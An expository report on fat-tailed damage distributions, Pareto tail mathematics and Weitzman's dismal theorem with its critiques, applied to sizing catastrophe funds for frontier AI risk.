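# Fat-tailed damage distributions and the sizing of catastrophe funds for AI risk

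## Catastrophe funds, expected loss and fat tails

A catastrophe fund is money that an industry pays in advance, usually under a legal duty, to cover rare and very large losses that the industry may cause. The United States has one for oil spills and the European Union has one for failing banks. Florida has a similar fund for hurricanes. The property insurers who pay into it don't cause the hurricanes, but the arithmetic is the same. Some writers want similar arrangements for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks of frontier AI. A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier AI firms share the liability when one of them causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for.

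### The numbers a fund needs

Whoever designs a fund has to fix a target, a limit, a levy and a time to fill.

The fund target is the balance that the fund should reach and hold. For the EU's Single Resolution Fund, which helps pay to wind up failing banks, the target is at least 1% of covered deposits (those protected by deposit insurance). The Single Resolution Board, which runs the fund, reported that it held over €81 billion at the end of 2025. That met the target, so banks owe no levy for 2026, the third year in a row without one.

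The fund limit is the most that the fund will pay for one event or in one year, and it can be far below the fund's balance. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax*, 2025), but §9509 of the Internal Revenue Code caps its payments at $1.5 billion per incident. Congress imposed a per-incident limit so that one spill would not deplete the fund, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service brief on the same tax.

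The levy is the compulsory charge that finances the fund. The oil fund's levy was 9 cents a barrel until it expired on 31 December 2025, according to the IRS, the US tax authority.

The time to fill a fund is its target divided by the yearly levy, if no claims arrive before then. The EU bank fund followed this rule closely. The Single Resolution Board set the total levy for 2016 at one eighth of 1.05% of covered deposits, according to an April 2025 judgment of the EU General Court, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria. The build-up period ended on 31 December 2023, according to the Board's *2026 SRF contributions cycle*.

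A fund that is still building its reserves can owe more than it holds. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund had $9.66 billion at the end of 2025 and a maximum obligation of $17 billion for a single season. The fund's *Claims-Paying Capacity Estimates* (2026) project a balance of $12.08 billion at the end of 2026 and indicate that a season bad enough to exhaust it would occur about once in 26 years. Collecting the $4.9 billion still needed to reach $17 billion would take between three and four years with premiums of roughly $1.35 billion a year, ignoring expenses and investment income and assuming no hurricane hits in the meantime.

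### The ordinary calculation

Insurers and fund managers normally start from the expected loss, the average of all possible losses with each weighted by its probability. The levy is then

levy = event frequency × mean severity + loading

where severity is the cost of an event once it has happened. The loading is whatever the payer owes above the expected payout, as a charge for uncertainty and for the capital that stands behind the promise. In practice expenses go in as well. *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, includes an exercise with 0.25 claims per policy and an average claim of $100, which gives an expected loss of $25. Fixed expenses add $10. A further 20% of the price goes on expenses that vary with it and 5% on profit and contingencies, so the price must be $35 divided by 0.75, or $46.67.

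Florida's calculation has the same structure. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund reports a modelled average annual loss of $0.980 billion for 2026 in its layer, the band of losses it covers once insurers have borne $11.93 billion themselves. Paragon Strategic Solutions' *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) adds 5% by judgment for coverages the models omit, $17.1 million for operating expenses, about $35 million for the cost of notes issued to keep cash ready, and a 25% surcharge that Florida law requires for building up cash. The result is $1.346 billion, about 1.37 times the modelled loss.

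Expected loss is a good guide for car insurance because an insurer with many similar, independent policies can rely on the law of large numbers, which keeps the average claim per policy close to the expected loss. *The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) considers an insurer with 10,000 independent policies, each with a 1% chance of a loss, that wants to keep its chance of insolvency at or below 0.5%. Charging 1.26 times the expected loss is enough. If each pair of policies has a correlation of just 0.001, the multiple rises to 1.85, and at 0.01 it reaches 3.58. The expected loss is the same in all three cases, but correlation makes it more likely that many policies will have losses together.

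Almost by definition, a catastrophe fund covers too few events for its average loss to be predictable. That alone would call for a heavy loading on top of the expected loss, but for some loss distributions the expected loss does not exist.

### Pareto tails

The standard model of such losses is the Pareto distribution. If L is the smallest loss that counts, the probability that a loss X exceeds some larger amount x is

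P(X > x) = (x/L)^(−α), for x ≥ L.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Doubling the loss divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α, which is four when α = 2 and two when α = 1.

Whether a mean exists follows from one integral. Differentiating the formula gives the density, αL^α x^(−α−1). The contribution to the mean from losses between L and some large amount M is the integral of x times that density, which for α other than 1 comes to

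[α/(α − 1)] · L · [1 − (L/M)^(α−1)].

If α is above 1, the term (L/M)^(α−1) shrinks to zero as M grows, and the mean approaches αL/(α − 1). If α is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the term and the mean both grow without bound. If α is exactly 1, the integral is L · ln(M/L), which also grows without bound, though slowly. The mean is therefore finite only if α is above 1.

The variance requires the same integral with x² in place of x. The integrand then falls as x^(1−α), so the integral converges only if α is above 2, and the variance is then αL²/[(α − 1)²(α − 2)]. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the general rule that the nth moment is infinite exactly when α is n or less.

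Any real set of losses has a finite average, but when the tail index α is 1 or below, Kousky and Cooke point out, that average tends to rise as more observations come in. When α is between 1 and 2, a true mean exists, but the historical average has infinite variance however many years of data it includes. Pooling also reduces risk more slowly. At α = 1.5, the typical error in an average of n independent losses shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many losses, compared with four times as many for a thin-tailed risk. For Pareto losses with an infinite mean, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) show in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* that spreading a position over several losses brings no benefit.

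When α is just above 1, the mean exists but is hardly usable. With L at $1 billion, the formula gives a mean of $3 billion at α = 1.5, $11 billion at α = 1.1 and $101 billion at α = 1.01. In the last case, about 99% of events cost less than the mean. *Pricing risk when distributions are fat tailed* (2016) concludes that when α is near 1, premiums based on weighted outcomes are highly sensitive to α, which insurers generally know only approximately.

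Pareto tails also matter for a fund because the expected excess over a threshold grows with the threshold. If a loss has passed some amount u, the probability that it exceeds x is (x/L)^(−α) divided by (u/L)^(−α), which is (x/u)^(−α). This is the original distribution with u in place of L, so the expected excess over u is u/(α − 1), provided α is above 1. At α = 1.5 it is 2u, so losses that pass $10 billion exceed that threshold by $20 billion on average, and losses that pass $100 billion exceed it by $200 billion on average. For an exponential distribution the expected excess is the same at every threshold, and for a normal distribution it shrinks as the threshold rises.

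In *Understanding the Improbable*, Conte and Kelly (2021) compare records for hurricane intensity and damage. When Hurricane Patricia became the most intense storm on record in 2015, it beat the previous record by 1.1%. The gaps in damage are larger. Katrina, the costliest US hurricane since 1980, did 10% more damage than the second costliest, which did 44% more than the third. The largest loss so far is therefore a poor guide for a fund estimating the size of the next record loss.

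### Two definitions of a fat tail

The economist Martin Weitzman, who started much of the debate about fat tails in climate policy, used the term broadly. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he calls a tail fat when the distribution's moment-generating function, the expected value of e^(tX), is infinite. Since e^(tX) grows exponentially, this happens whenever the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Pareto distributions have fat tails by this definition, as does the lognormal, the distribution of a variable whose logarithm is normal.

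Conte and Kelly use a narrower definition, in which a tail is fat only if it eventually behaves like a Pareto tail, with the density falling as a power of the loss. They class the lognormal as "heavy-tailed" rather than fat-tailed. The distinction matters in practice because a lognormal loss has a finite mean and variance. These may be very hard to estimate, but the ordinary levy formula still gives a finite result. This report uses "fat tail" in the narrower sense from here on.

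### An illustrative example

Suppose that AI events costing at least $1 billion occur once every ten years on average, and that their severity follows a Pareto distribution with L = $1 billion and α of 1.5, 1 or 0.5. These figures, used throughout, were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimated from AI losses. The average interval between events costing more than x is 10(x/L)^α years.

| Tail index α | Median event | Mean event, no ceiling | Event above $100 billion | Event above $1 trillion |
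|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 billion | $3 billion | once in 10,000 years | once in about 316,000 years |
| 1 | $2 billion | infinite | once in 1,000 years | once in 10,000 years |
| 0.5 | $4 billion | infinite | once in 100 years | once in about 316 years |

In any of the three rows, about three events would occur in thirty years, most of them probably costing a few billion dollars. But the interval between trillion-dollar events differs by a factor of a thousand across the rows.

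The chosen values are similar to those found for other hazards. Chen and Wang collect published tail indices of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses, so an index below 1 has credible precedent. The index for AI losses would still have to be estimated by fitting tails to data.

### Three claims about infinite losses

Arguments about fat tails often conflate three claims, any one of which can hold without the others: that the expected money loss is infinite, that the expected welfare loss is infinite, and that both are finite but depend on an assumed ceiling.

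An unbounded Pareto distribution with α at or below 1 has an infinite expected loss. Chen and Wang accept that no economy can lose an infinite sum, but they defend such models because in many situations they fit the losses better than finite-mean models do. A fund never pays more than its limit, so its expected payout is finite in every row of the table. In these models the loss to society is unbounded, and someone other than the fund bears whatever exceeds the limit.

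Expected welfare can be finite even when the expected payoff in money is infinite, because a dollar matters more to people who have little. The classic example is the St Petersburg lottery, which pays 2^n dollars with probability 2^(−n), so each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected payoff and the total is infinite. If a player values money by its logarithm, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, the expected utility is finite, and the lottery is worth the same as a sure $4, ignoring the player's existing wealth.

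In Weitzman's model, the expected loss of consumption is finite because people can't lose more than they have. But future consumption can come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, and an extra unit becomes so valuable near zero that its expected value is infinite. This is the core of his dismal theorem, which shows that uncertainty about a distribution's scale can make the value of a sure unit of future consumption grow without bound. The theorem doesn't depend on an infinite expected money loss, so a fund designer can't answer it just by ruling out a tail index α below 1.

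Designers will meet the claim about ceilings most often. Conte and Kelly note that upper bounds must exist in practice, and that an estimated infinite moment means only that the data contain few or no observations near the bound. Setting a ceiling, the largest loss to society that the analysis allows, makes the expected loss finite, but α determines how much that figure depends on the ceiling chosen. If every loss above the ceiling in the example is counted as exactly that amount, a ceiling of $1 trillion gives a mean cost per event of $2.94 billion at α = 1.5, $7.9 billion at α = 1 and $62 billion at α = 0.5. With a ceiling of $100 trillion, the figures become $2.99 billion, $12.5 billion and $631 billion. The choice of ceiling barely matters at α = 1.5, where the ordinary calculation still works, but at α = 0.5 a ceiling a hundred times higher makes the expected loss ten times larger, with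 no change in the evidence about AI.

Weitzman raises the same difficulty about welfare. He sets a floor under consumption to keep his model's answer finite, but warns that the answer is then very sensitive to a bound that nobody really understands. He makes an exception for cases where strong prior knowledge limits total damages, such as when a risk can affect only one small part of what a society owns.

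## Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman set a lower bound on consumption because his model has no finite answer without one. This is true even though the model uses a standard utility function and a normal distribution, with a finite amount of data about the distribution's spread. A normal distribution has thin tails when its spread is known exactly, but uncertainty about the spread gives the distribution of outcomes a fat tail.

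### The price of a sure unit of future consumption

The model in Weitzman's 2009 paper has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Present consumption is set to 1. Future consumption, C, is what people have left after all damage from climate change, so C = 0.9 means they are 10% worse off than today. The logarithm, Y = ln C, is easier to work with. Y = 0 means no change, and Y ≈ −4.6 means people have lost 99% of their consumption.

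People value consumption according to

U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1 − η),

where η is relative risk aversion, which sets how fast the value of an extra unit rises as consumption falls. That value is C^(−η). Weitzman takes η = 2 as a plausible figure. An extra unit is then worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it.

How much would society give up today for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the future? Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, derives the answer by setting the welfare lost now equal to the expected welfare gained later. Because the value of a unit today is 1, the price is

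E[M] = β E[C^(−η)] = β E[exp(−ηY)].

Economists call M the stochastic discount factor. The constant β, between 0 and 1, gives future welfare less weight simply because it comes later. Weitzman uses this price as an index of what uncertainty about the future costs today.

If Y is normal with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the price is finite:

E[M] = β exp(−ημ + ½η²s²).

Suppose consumption grows by about 2% a year for two centuries, so that μ = 4 and people end up about 55 times richer. Let η = 2 and β = 1. If s = 1, a sure dollar in two centuries is worth a quarter of a cent today, because its recipients will probably be rich. If s = 2, it is worth $1, and if s = 3, about $22,000. The spread s is squared inside an exponential, so an error in s can change this value enormously.

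### From a normal distribution to a Student-t

In the climate case, s stands loosely for the unknown multiplier that turns greenhouse gases into warming and then into damage. Weitzman supposes that the analyst uses Bayes' rule to infer s from n independent observations of Y, which he interprets very abstractly as the findings of n studies. He treats μ as known because an unknown μ would complicate the notation without changing the result.

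The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution for s before seeing any data:

p(s) ∝ s^(−k).

A larger k puts less weight on large values of s, so Weitzman interprets k as the strength of prior knowledge. He chooses a power of s because only that form makes the analysis independent of the unit of measurement. The usual "uninformative" choice is k = 1, which spreads probability evenly over ln s.

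Next come the data. If v is the average squared distance of the observations from μ, the likelihood of seeing them is

L(s) ∝ s^(−n) exp(−nv/2s²).

When s is very large, the exponential is close to 1 and the likelihood falls only as s^(−n). Each observation near the mean lowers the likelihood of a huge s, but only by one factor of 1/s. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives an updated distribution proportional to s^(−(n+k)) exp(−nv/2s²).

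To predict Y, the analyst averages the normal distribution over every possible s:

f(y) ∝ ∫ (1/s) exp(−(y − μ)²/2s²) · s^(−(n+k)) exp(−nv/2s²) ds.

The two exponentials combine into one that contains nv + (y − μ)². Measuring s in units of the square root of that sum moves everything that depends on y outside the integral, which leaves

f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+k)/2).

This is a Student-t distribution, the bell-shaped curve that statisticians use when estimating a spread from a sample, with n + k − 1 degrees of freedom. The text of the 2009 paper says n + k, an error that doesn't affect the theorem. The paper's formula implies one fewer, and the earlier working paper, Weitzman (2007), *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, correctly gives n for k = 1.

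The tail is fat because f(y) is a mixture of normal curves of different widths. Narrow curves supply most of the probability in the middle, but wide ones supply nearly all of it far out, so data from the middle reveal little about the tail. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fits a normal and a Pareto distribution to the same two probabilities for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause: 50% for at least 3°C and 15% for at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 6°C is then 2% under the normal distribution and 6% under the Pareto. The chance of at least 10°C is 0.00007% under the normal and 1.4% under the Pareto.

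Far from the mean, f(y) falls as |y|^(−(n+k)), so its tail index is n + k − 1. This index describes the logarithm of consumption, not dollar losses. With n = 10 observations and k = 1, the index is 10, far above the 0.6 to 1.5 that researchers report for earthquake losses. The distribution has a finite mean and variance, but the price of future consumption still diverges.

### The race in the tail

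Putting the Student-t into the price gives

E[M] = β ∫ exp(−ηy) f(y) dy.

As y falls towards minus infinity, the probability density shrinks as a power of |y|, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially in |y|. With n + k = 11, doubling the fall in log consumption divides the density by about 2,000. At η = 2, the same doubling multiplies the value of an extra unit by 403 if the fall goes from 3 to 6, by 2,981 if it goes from 4 to 8, and by 485 million if it goes from 10 to 20. Once the fall is large enough, the value grows faster than the density shrinks, so the integral of their product is infinite.

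More observations raise the power, but an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the integral is infinite for every finite n and every k. Discounting doesn't change this, because an infinite price multiplied by any positive β is still infinite. A discount rate of 1% a year over two centuries, for example, gives β of about 0.13. Weitzman therefore suggests that climate economists' long argument about the right discount rate may matter less than the argument about how bad a disaster could be.

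Geweke found an example of this kind before Weitzman did. *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (Geweke, 2001) showed that, with this utility function, whether expected utility exists at all is sensitive to the choice of distribution and to changes in prior information. According to *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* (Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues, 2012), Geweke's examples include both a Student-t and a lognormal distribution that people learn about by Bayesian updating. Weitzman says that he rediscovered the example independently while working on discounting. Michael Schwarz's 1999 doctoral thesis had already proved that uncertainty about scale generally produces a power-law tail. Millner credits Weitzman with combining the two results and working out their implications for climate policy.

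### Beyond the normal distribution

The result doesn't require a normal distribution. If log consumption is Y = μ + sZ, where Z has a mean of zero and a variance of one, then a moderately bad draw of Z = −1 puts log consumption s below its mean, and the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to exp(ηs). The probability of a scale as large as s falls only as a power of s, so a moderately bad draw combined with an enormous scale is enough to make the price diverge. This can happen even if Z has a strict lower limit, which would rule out unlimited catastrophe if s were known.

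The exact form of the utility function also matters little, because Weitzman assumes only that relative risk aversion stays above some positive number at every level of consumption.

The prior matters more. The price is finite if the prior excludes values of s above some limit, or if it falls fast enough as s grows. A prior that falls as a power of s never falls fast enough, and in the normal case the prior has to fall about as fast as exp(−½η²s²). Weitzman concedes that both kinds of prior remove the infinity, but he replies that the price then depends heavily on the prior's parameters, which cannot be estimated from the data because the data contain almost no information about very large s.

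### The floor under consumption

To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumes a level of consumption, D, below which society dies. He sets the utility of death at zero and the utility of any C above D at

U(C; D) = [C^(1−η) − D^(1−η)]/(1 − η).

To choose D, Weitzman borrows the value of a statistical life (VSL) from the economics of personal safety. The VSL is the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Weitzman's VSL-like parameter, λ, applies the same idea to a civilisation and is expressed in multiples of present consumption.

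Suppose that society accepts a small probability q of ruin in return for extra consumption A(q), and that the exchange leaves it exactly as well off as before:

(1 − q) · U(1 + A(q); D) = U(1; D).

Differentiating at q = 0 gives A′(0) = U(1; D), because an extra unit is worth 1 when consumption is 1. This rate of exchange is λ, so

λ = [D^(1−η) − 1]/(η − 1).

Solving for the floor gives

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)).

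At η = 2 this is D = 1/(1 + λ). Estimates of the value of a statistical life are very roughly 100 times annual consumption per head, which would put the floor at about 1% of present consumption. Weitzman thinks λ for civilisation, or for life on Earth, is presumably much higher. At λ = 1,000 the floor is 0.1%.

The formula requires η above 1 if λ can be arbitrarily large. With η below 1, losing everything reduces utility by only a finite amount, so λ cannot exceed 1/(1 − η). At η = 0.5 that maximum is 2, far below the values that people's choices about their own safety imply.

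The floor caps the value of an extra unit at D^(−η). At η = 2 the cap is about 10,000 for λ = 100 and about a million for λ = 1,000, so raising λ tenfold raises the cap roughly a hundredfold. The price is now finite for any given λ, and the dismal theorem describes what happens to it as λ grows:

for any given n and k, E[M | λ] → ∞ as λ → ∞.

### Why more data do not cure the problem

For any fixed λ, the price converges to its true value as n grows, because additional data lower the estimated probability of consumption near the floor. But the number of observations needed to get close to the true value depends on λ, and no finite number is enough for every λ. The convergence is therefore pointwise but not uniform in λ.

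To show the difference, we keep μ = 4, η = 2 and β = 1 from the earlier illustration, set k = 1, and assume that the observations always have an average squared distance of 1 from the mean. The table gives the value today of a sure dollar in two centuries.

| Observations | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 | λ = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 cents | 67 cents | $9.60 | $14 trillion |
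| 30 | 0.36 cents | 0.37 cents | 0.37 cents | $1.30 |
| 100 | 0.27 cents | 0.27 cents | 0.27 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Scale known exactly | 0.25 cents | 0.25 cents | 0.25 cents | 0.25 cents |

In every column, the price approaches a quarter of a cent as observations accumulate. In every row except the last, the price eventually grows without limit as λ rises, although with 100 observations it doesn't double until λ is around 10^55.

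The table supports Weitzman where data are scarce. With ten observations, raising λ from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the price by more than a hundred, and nobody can say with confidence which λ is right for a civilisation. With thirty good observations, the price barely changes across that range. Weitzman accepts that ordinary analysis works when n + k is large enough relative to λ.

However, the model assumes independent draws from one unchanging process, and thirty studies do not necessarily provide thirty independent observations, because real studies often share data and methods. Weitzman also thinks his argument is much stronger when the process changes over time, as it does when people raise greenhouse gas levels far beyond their past range.

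Computer simulation has the same difficulty. With ten observations and λ = 1,000, just over half of the 67 cents comes from outcomes at or below the floor, whose combined probability is about one in 2.8 million. A simulation with 100,000 random runs has a more than 95% chance of including none of these outcomes, in which case its price would be far too low. Weitzman advises modellers to sample the worst scenarios much more heavily than their probabilities warrant, and to cut off the tail only at losses of 99% of consumption or more.

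### What society would pay to remove a risk of ruin

Weitzman gives a numerical example that needs no fat tail. Society faces a 0.5% chance of ruin and otherwise keeps its present consumption. The unknown is w, the share of that consumption society would give up to remove the risk.

At η = 2, the utility function with the floor becomes

U(C; D) = 1/D − 1/C = 1 + λ − 1/C,

and present consumption has a utility of λ. Society is indifferent when the utility of paying for safety equals the expected utility of taking the risk:

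1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q)λ.

Cancelling λ and rearranging gives 1/(1 − w) = 1 + qλ, and therefore

w = qλ/(1 + qλ).

| λ | Floor D | qλ, with q = 0.005 | Share of consumption society would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% | 0.5 | 0.5/1.5 = 33% |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | 5 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 10,000 | about 0.01% | 50 | 50/51 = 98% |

The middle row is Weitzman's own example. If ruin counted only as the loss of all consumption, removing this risk would be worth 0.5% of consumption. The rest of the 83% comes from λ, a round number that Weitzman picked for this example to represent something larger than the value of individual lives.

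Risk aversion has a smaller effect, and in an unexpected direction. For any η above 1, the same algebra gives

w = 1 − [1 + (η − 1)qλ]^(−1/(η−1)).

With λ = 1,000, society would pay 92% of consumption at η = 1.5 and 70% at η = 3. Higher risk aversion (η) lowers the payment because λ already fixes how bad ruin is, and a higher η makes giving up a large share of consumption more painful.

### What the theorem does not imply

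The price in the theorem diverges because the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The dollar loss stays finite, since society cannot lose more than it has. If consumption falls to 1% of today's level, the loss is 99%, and if it falls to 0.1%, the loss is 99.9%, which is less than 1% larger in dollars. At η = 2, however, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times its value today in the first case and a million times in the second.

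The theorem concerns the value of preventing losses large enough to leave society close to ruin. No levy based on expected claims measures that value. The theorem does not change a catastrophe fund's expected payout, because the levy formula gives every dollar the same weight.

The theorem does not imply that society should spend everything on prevention. The infinite price applies to the first tiny amount of consumption that society can send to the future with certainty. Once a larger amount is sure to arrive, consumption can no longer fall to zero, and the price of a further unit is finite. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that when such transfers are possible, the best amount to spend is finite. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), his reply to the economist William Nordhaus, Weitzman says that nobody would really pay 100% of output.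 He treats the infinity as a warning that the treatment of the tail can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

The theorem also does not establish whether a catastrophe is likely. Weitzman stresses that the worst outcomes will probably never happen, and compares climate change to the Cuban missile crisis, which justified great concern at the time even though it ended without a nuclear war.

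### Weitzman's advice on cost-benefit analysis

Weitzman warns against abandoning cost-benefit analysis because of the theorem, since he still values it as a source of empirical discipline. He also warns against treating λ as just another parameter to estimate and then carrying on as usual. In his reply to Nordhaus, he writes that economists should run the calculations with many different assumptions about tail probabilities and extreme damage. They should respect any conclusion that holds under all of them, and they should not be surprised if few do.

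In his 2009 paper, Weitzman places the burden on analysts who leave out the tail to explain why it has no important effect on their results. He lists several possible disasters besides climate change, including runaway computer systems, but doesn't claim that every imaginable disaster deserves the same treatment. He judges each by comparing how much people know about the possible scale of the harm, from data and prior knowledge, with how much they stand to lose.

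## Objections to the theorem and the replies

Weitzman's critics mostly accept his mathematics and dispute his assumptions. They doubt that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad, that the tail is as fat as he supposes, or that it extends without limit. They also point out that an infinite price for one guaranteed unit of future consumption doesn't settle how much to spend on any real policy, and that people may learn enough to change course. Weitzman usually replied that even a finite price would depend on numbers nobody knows.

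### How bad near-zero consumption is

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, tests the utility function with the example of an asteroid that might destroy humanity and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If relative risk aversion (η) is constant and above 1, zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, so society should pay however small the probability is, even at 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus finds this unrealistic. He would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

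Weitzman had already put a finite value on ruin with his floor under consumption. He also replied that Nordhaus's own climate models use a utility function with constant relative risk aversion. If that function is wrong for extreme losses, Weitzman argued, Nordhaus's conclusions also depend on an uncertain choice of utility function.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, caps the value of an extra unit of consumption. In his model, T degrees of warming reduce consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + T), so an extra unit is worth (1 + T)^η. He compares two distributions of warming, both with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. One is exponential with a mean of 2°C, and the other has a Pareto tail with a tail index of 4/3 and a mean of 3°C. At η = 2, the expected value of an extra unit is 13 under the exponential distribution and infinite under the Pareto.

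Pindyck then supposes that the value stops rising at some temperature. The table gives the results of his formulas for several such temperatures, again at η = 2.

| Value stops rising at | Consumption left | Expected value, exponential tail | Expected value, Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100°C | 1% | 13.0 | 63.1 |
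| Never | – | 13 | infinite |

With the cap at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives a higher value than the fat-tailed one because it puts more probability on moderate warming. Pindyck is therefore right that a fat tail doesn't always justify more spending. But moving the cap from 10°C to 100°C raises the thin-tailed value by 3%, while the fat-tailed value grows almost fivefold. Pindyck suggests basing the cap on the value of a statistical life, or on a multiple of it if a catastrophe would also take the lives of future generations, but that multiple is as hard to choose as Weitzman's λ.

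Millner prefers a smooth function to an abrupt cap. He makes the value of an extra unit proportional to

(ν + C/η)^(−η).

Setting ν to zero gives Weitzman's function. Any positive ν keeps the function finite at zero consumption. Relative risk aversion is then C/(ν + C/η), which falls to zero as consumption C does. Millner calculates the price of future consumption with η = 4 and a very fat-tailed Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom. The price changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes once ν is above 1.

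So the price can be finite and stable even with a fat tail. But the stable range implies low risk aversion. If ν is at least 1, relative risk aversion at today's consumption is below 1 for every η, and at most 0.8 in Millner's example. Pindyck places values of 2 and 3 well within the consensus range. An analyst who chooses ν above 1 must therefore accept that people are less cautious about ordinary losses than economists usually assume. Conte and Kelly report that some estimates of ν are far above 1 and others are negative.

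Millner adds that choosing between policies may be easier than valuing them. He relies on Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem that, if utility is bounded and one policy is strictly better than another, changing the outcomes of events below some small probability cannot reverse the ranking. But that probability depends on the bound, so an analyst who allows ruin to be worse can safely ignore only rarer events.

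Bounded utility for each person doesn't guarantee bounded welfare for society either. Millner considers people with utility −(v + C)^(−φ), which is finite at zero consumption. He assumes that φ follows a gamma distribution across people, so a tiny minority is extremely averse to risk. If v = 0.1 and the gamma distribution has a scale of 1, the sum of everyone's utility is minus infinity whenever consumption falls below about 27% of today's level. Millner concedes that φ may have an upper limit, which would remove the infinity. His example still shows that a small sample of moderately risk-averse people may be a poor guide to what a whole society would pay.

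He also questions using average utility to model catastrophes, since a disaster that destroys most consumption would kill many people. He proposes counting each life by how far its utility exceeds a fixed critical level, which reduces the weight of catastrophes in total welfare.

### Which utility functions work with fat tails

More generally, whether expected utility is finite depends on both the utility function and the distribution. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1974 that if utility is increasing, concave and bounded below, every gamble with a finite expected payoff has finite expected utility. Utility with constant relative risk aversion η meets this condition only when η is below 1. Even then, the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption can be infinite, because it depends on how much an extra unit adds to utility, not on the level of utility.

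Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Economics meets statistics*, derive a condition for the price to be finite. They assume that as consumption rises, absolute risk aversion, −U″/U′, does not rise and relative risk aversion does not fall. The price is then finite for every distribution if and only if the integral of absolute risk aversion from zero to some positive level of consumption is finite. Because −U″/U′ is the rate at which ln U′ falls, this is equivalent to marginal utility being finite at zero consumption. Constant relative risk aversion violates this condition for every positive η.

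They propose a function that passes, which they call Pareto utility:

U(C) = 1 − [m/(C + m)]^k.

It belongs to the same family as Millner's function. Their calibration corresponds to η = 2.5 and ν = 0.1 in his notation, with consumption measured relative to roughly today's level. This gives a relative risk aversion of 2 at present consumption, so it avoids the low risk aversion that Millner's stable range requires. But ν = 0.1 is in the range where Millner found the price to be very sensitive.

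Ikefuji and colleagues then test how much the best policy changes, using a simplified version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, with two ten-year periods and a random shock to output. At a moderate level of uncertainty, replacing a normal shock with a Student-t shock raises the probability that half the world's population falls into extreme poverty by a factor of about 43,000, but the best cut in emissions in the first decade stays at 9.1%. Raising k from 1.5 to 2 increases that cut to 11.9%. They conclude, against Weitzman, that the best policy is robust to reasonable changes in the inputs.

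That conclusion needs a qualification, because in their equations the spread of the random shock does not depend on emissions, so cutting emissions cannot thin the tail. This makes it less surprising that a fatter tail leaves the best emissions cut almost unchanged. Weitzman, by contrast, was concerned with policies that might keep society out of the tail.

### How fat the tail is

Nordhaus looked for evidence in economic history by measuring declines in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. About 11% of the periods contained a decline of at least 15%, and in 1.1% of country-years the decline exceeded 50%. War and commodity price turmoil caused many of the worst cases. He fitted a Pareto distribution to the declines. The tail index was 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%, with a standard error of 0.75 that he thinks is too small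 because his periods overlap.

If the probability that consumption falls below C shrinks as C^α, then the expected value of C^(−η), and therefore the price, is finite only when α is above η. At η = 2, all of Nordhaus's central estimates give a finite price. At η = 3, the estimate for the worst declines gives an infinite price. Nordhaus puts the threshold for η one unit higher, at α + 1, because he applies a condition on the probability density to an index he estimated from cumulative probabilities.

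A larger difference between the two models is in their tails. In Nordhaus's model, the chance of a given fall in consumption shrinks as a power of consumption, and therefore exponentially in the logarithm of consumption. Weitzman's Student-t distribution has a power tail in that logarithm, so extreme ruin is far more likely. Nordhaus recognises that this is a separate assumption. His data show that national disasters have thinner tails than Weitzman's distribution, but in every case the rest of the world survived and could trade or send aid, so the data are weaker evidence about a collapse that affects every country at once.

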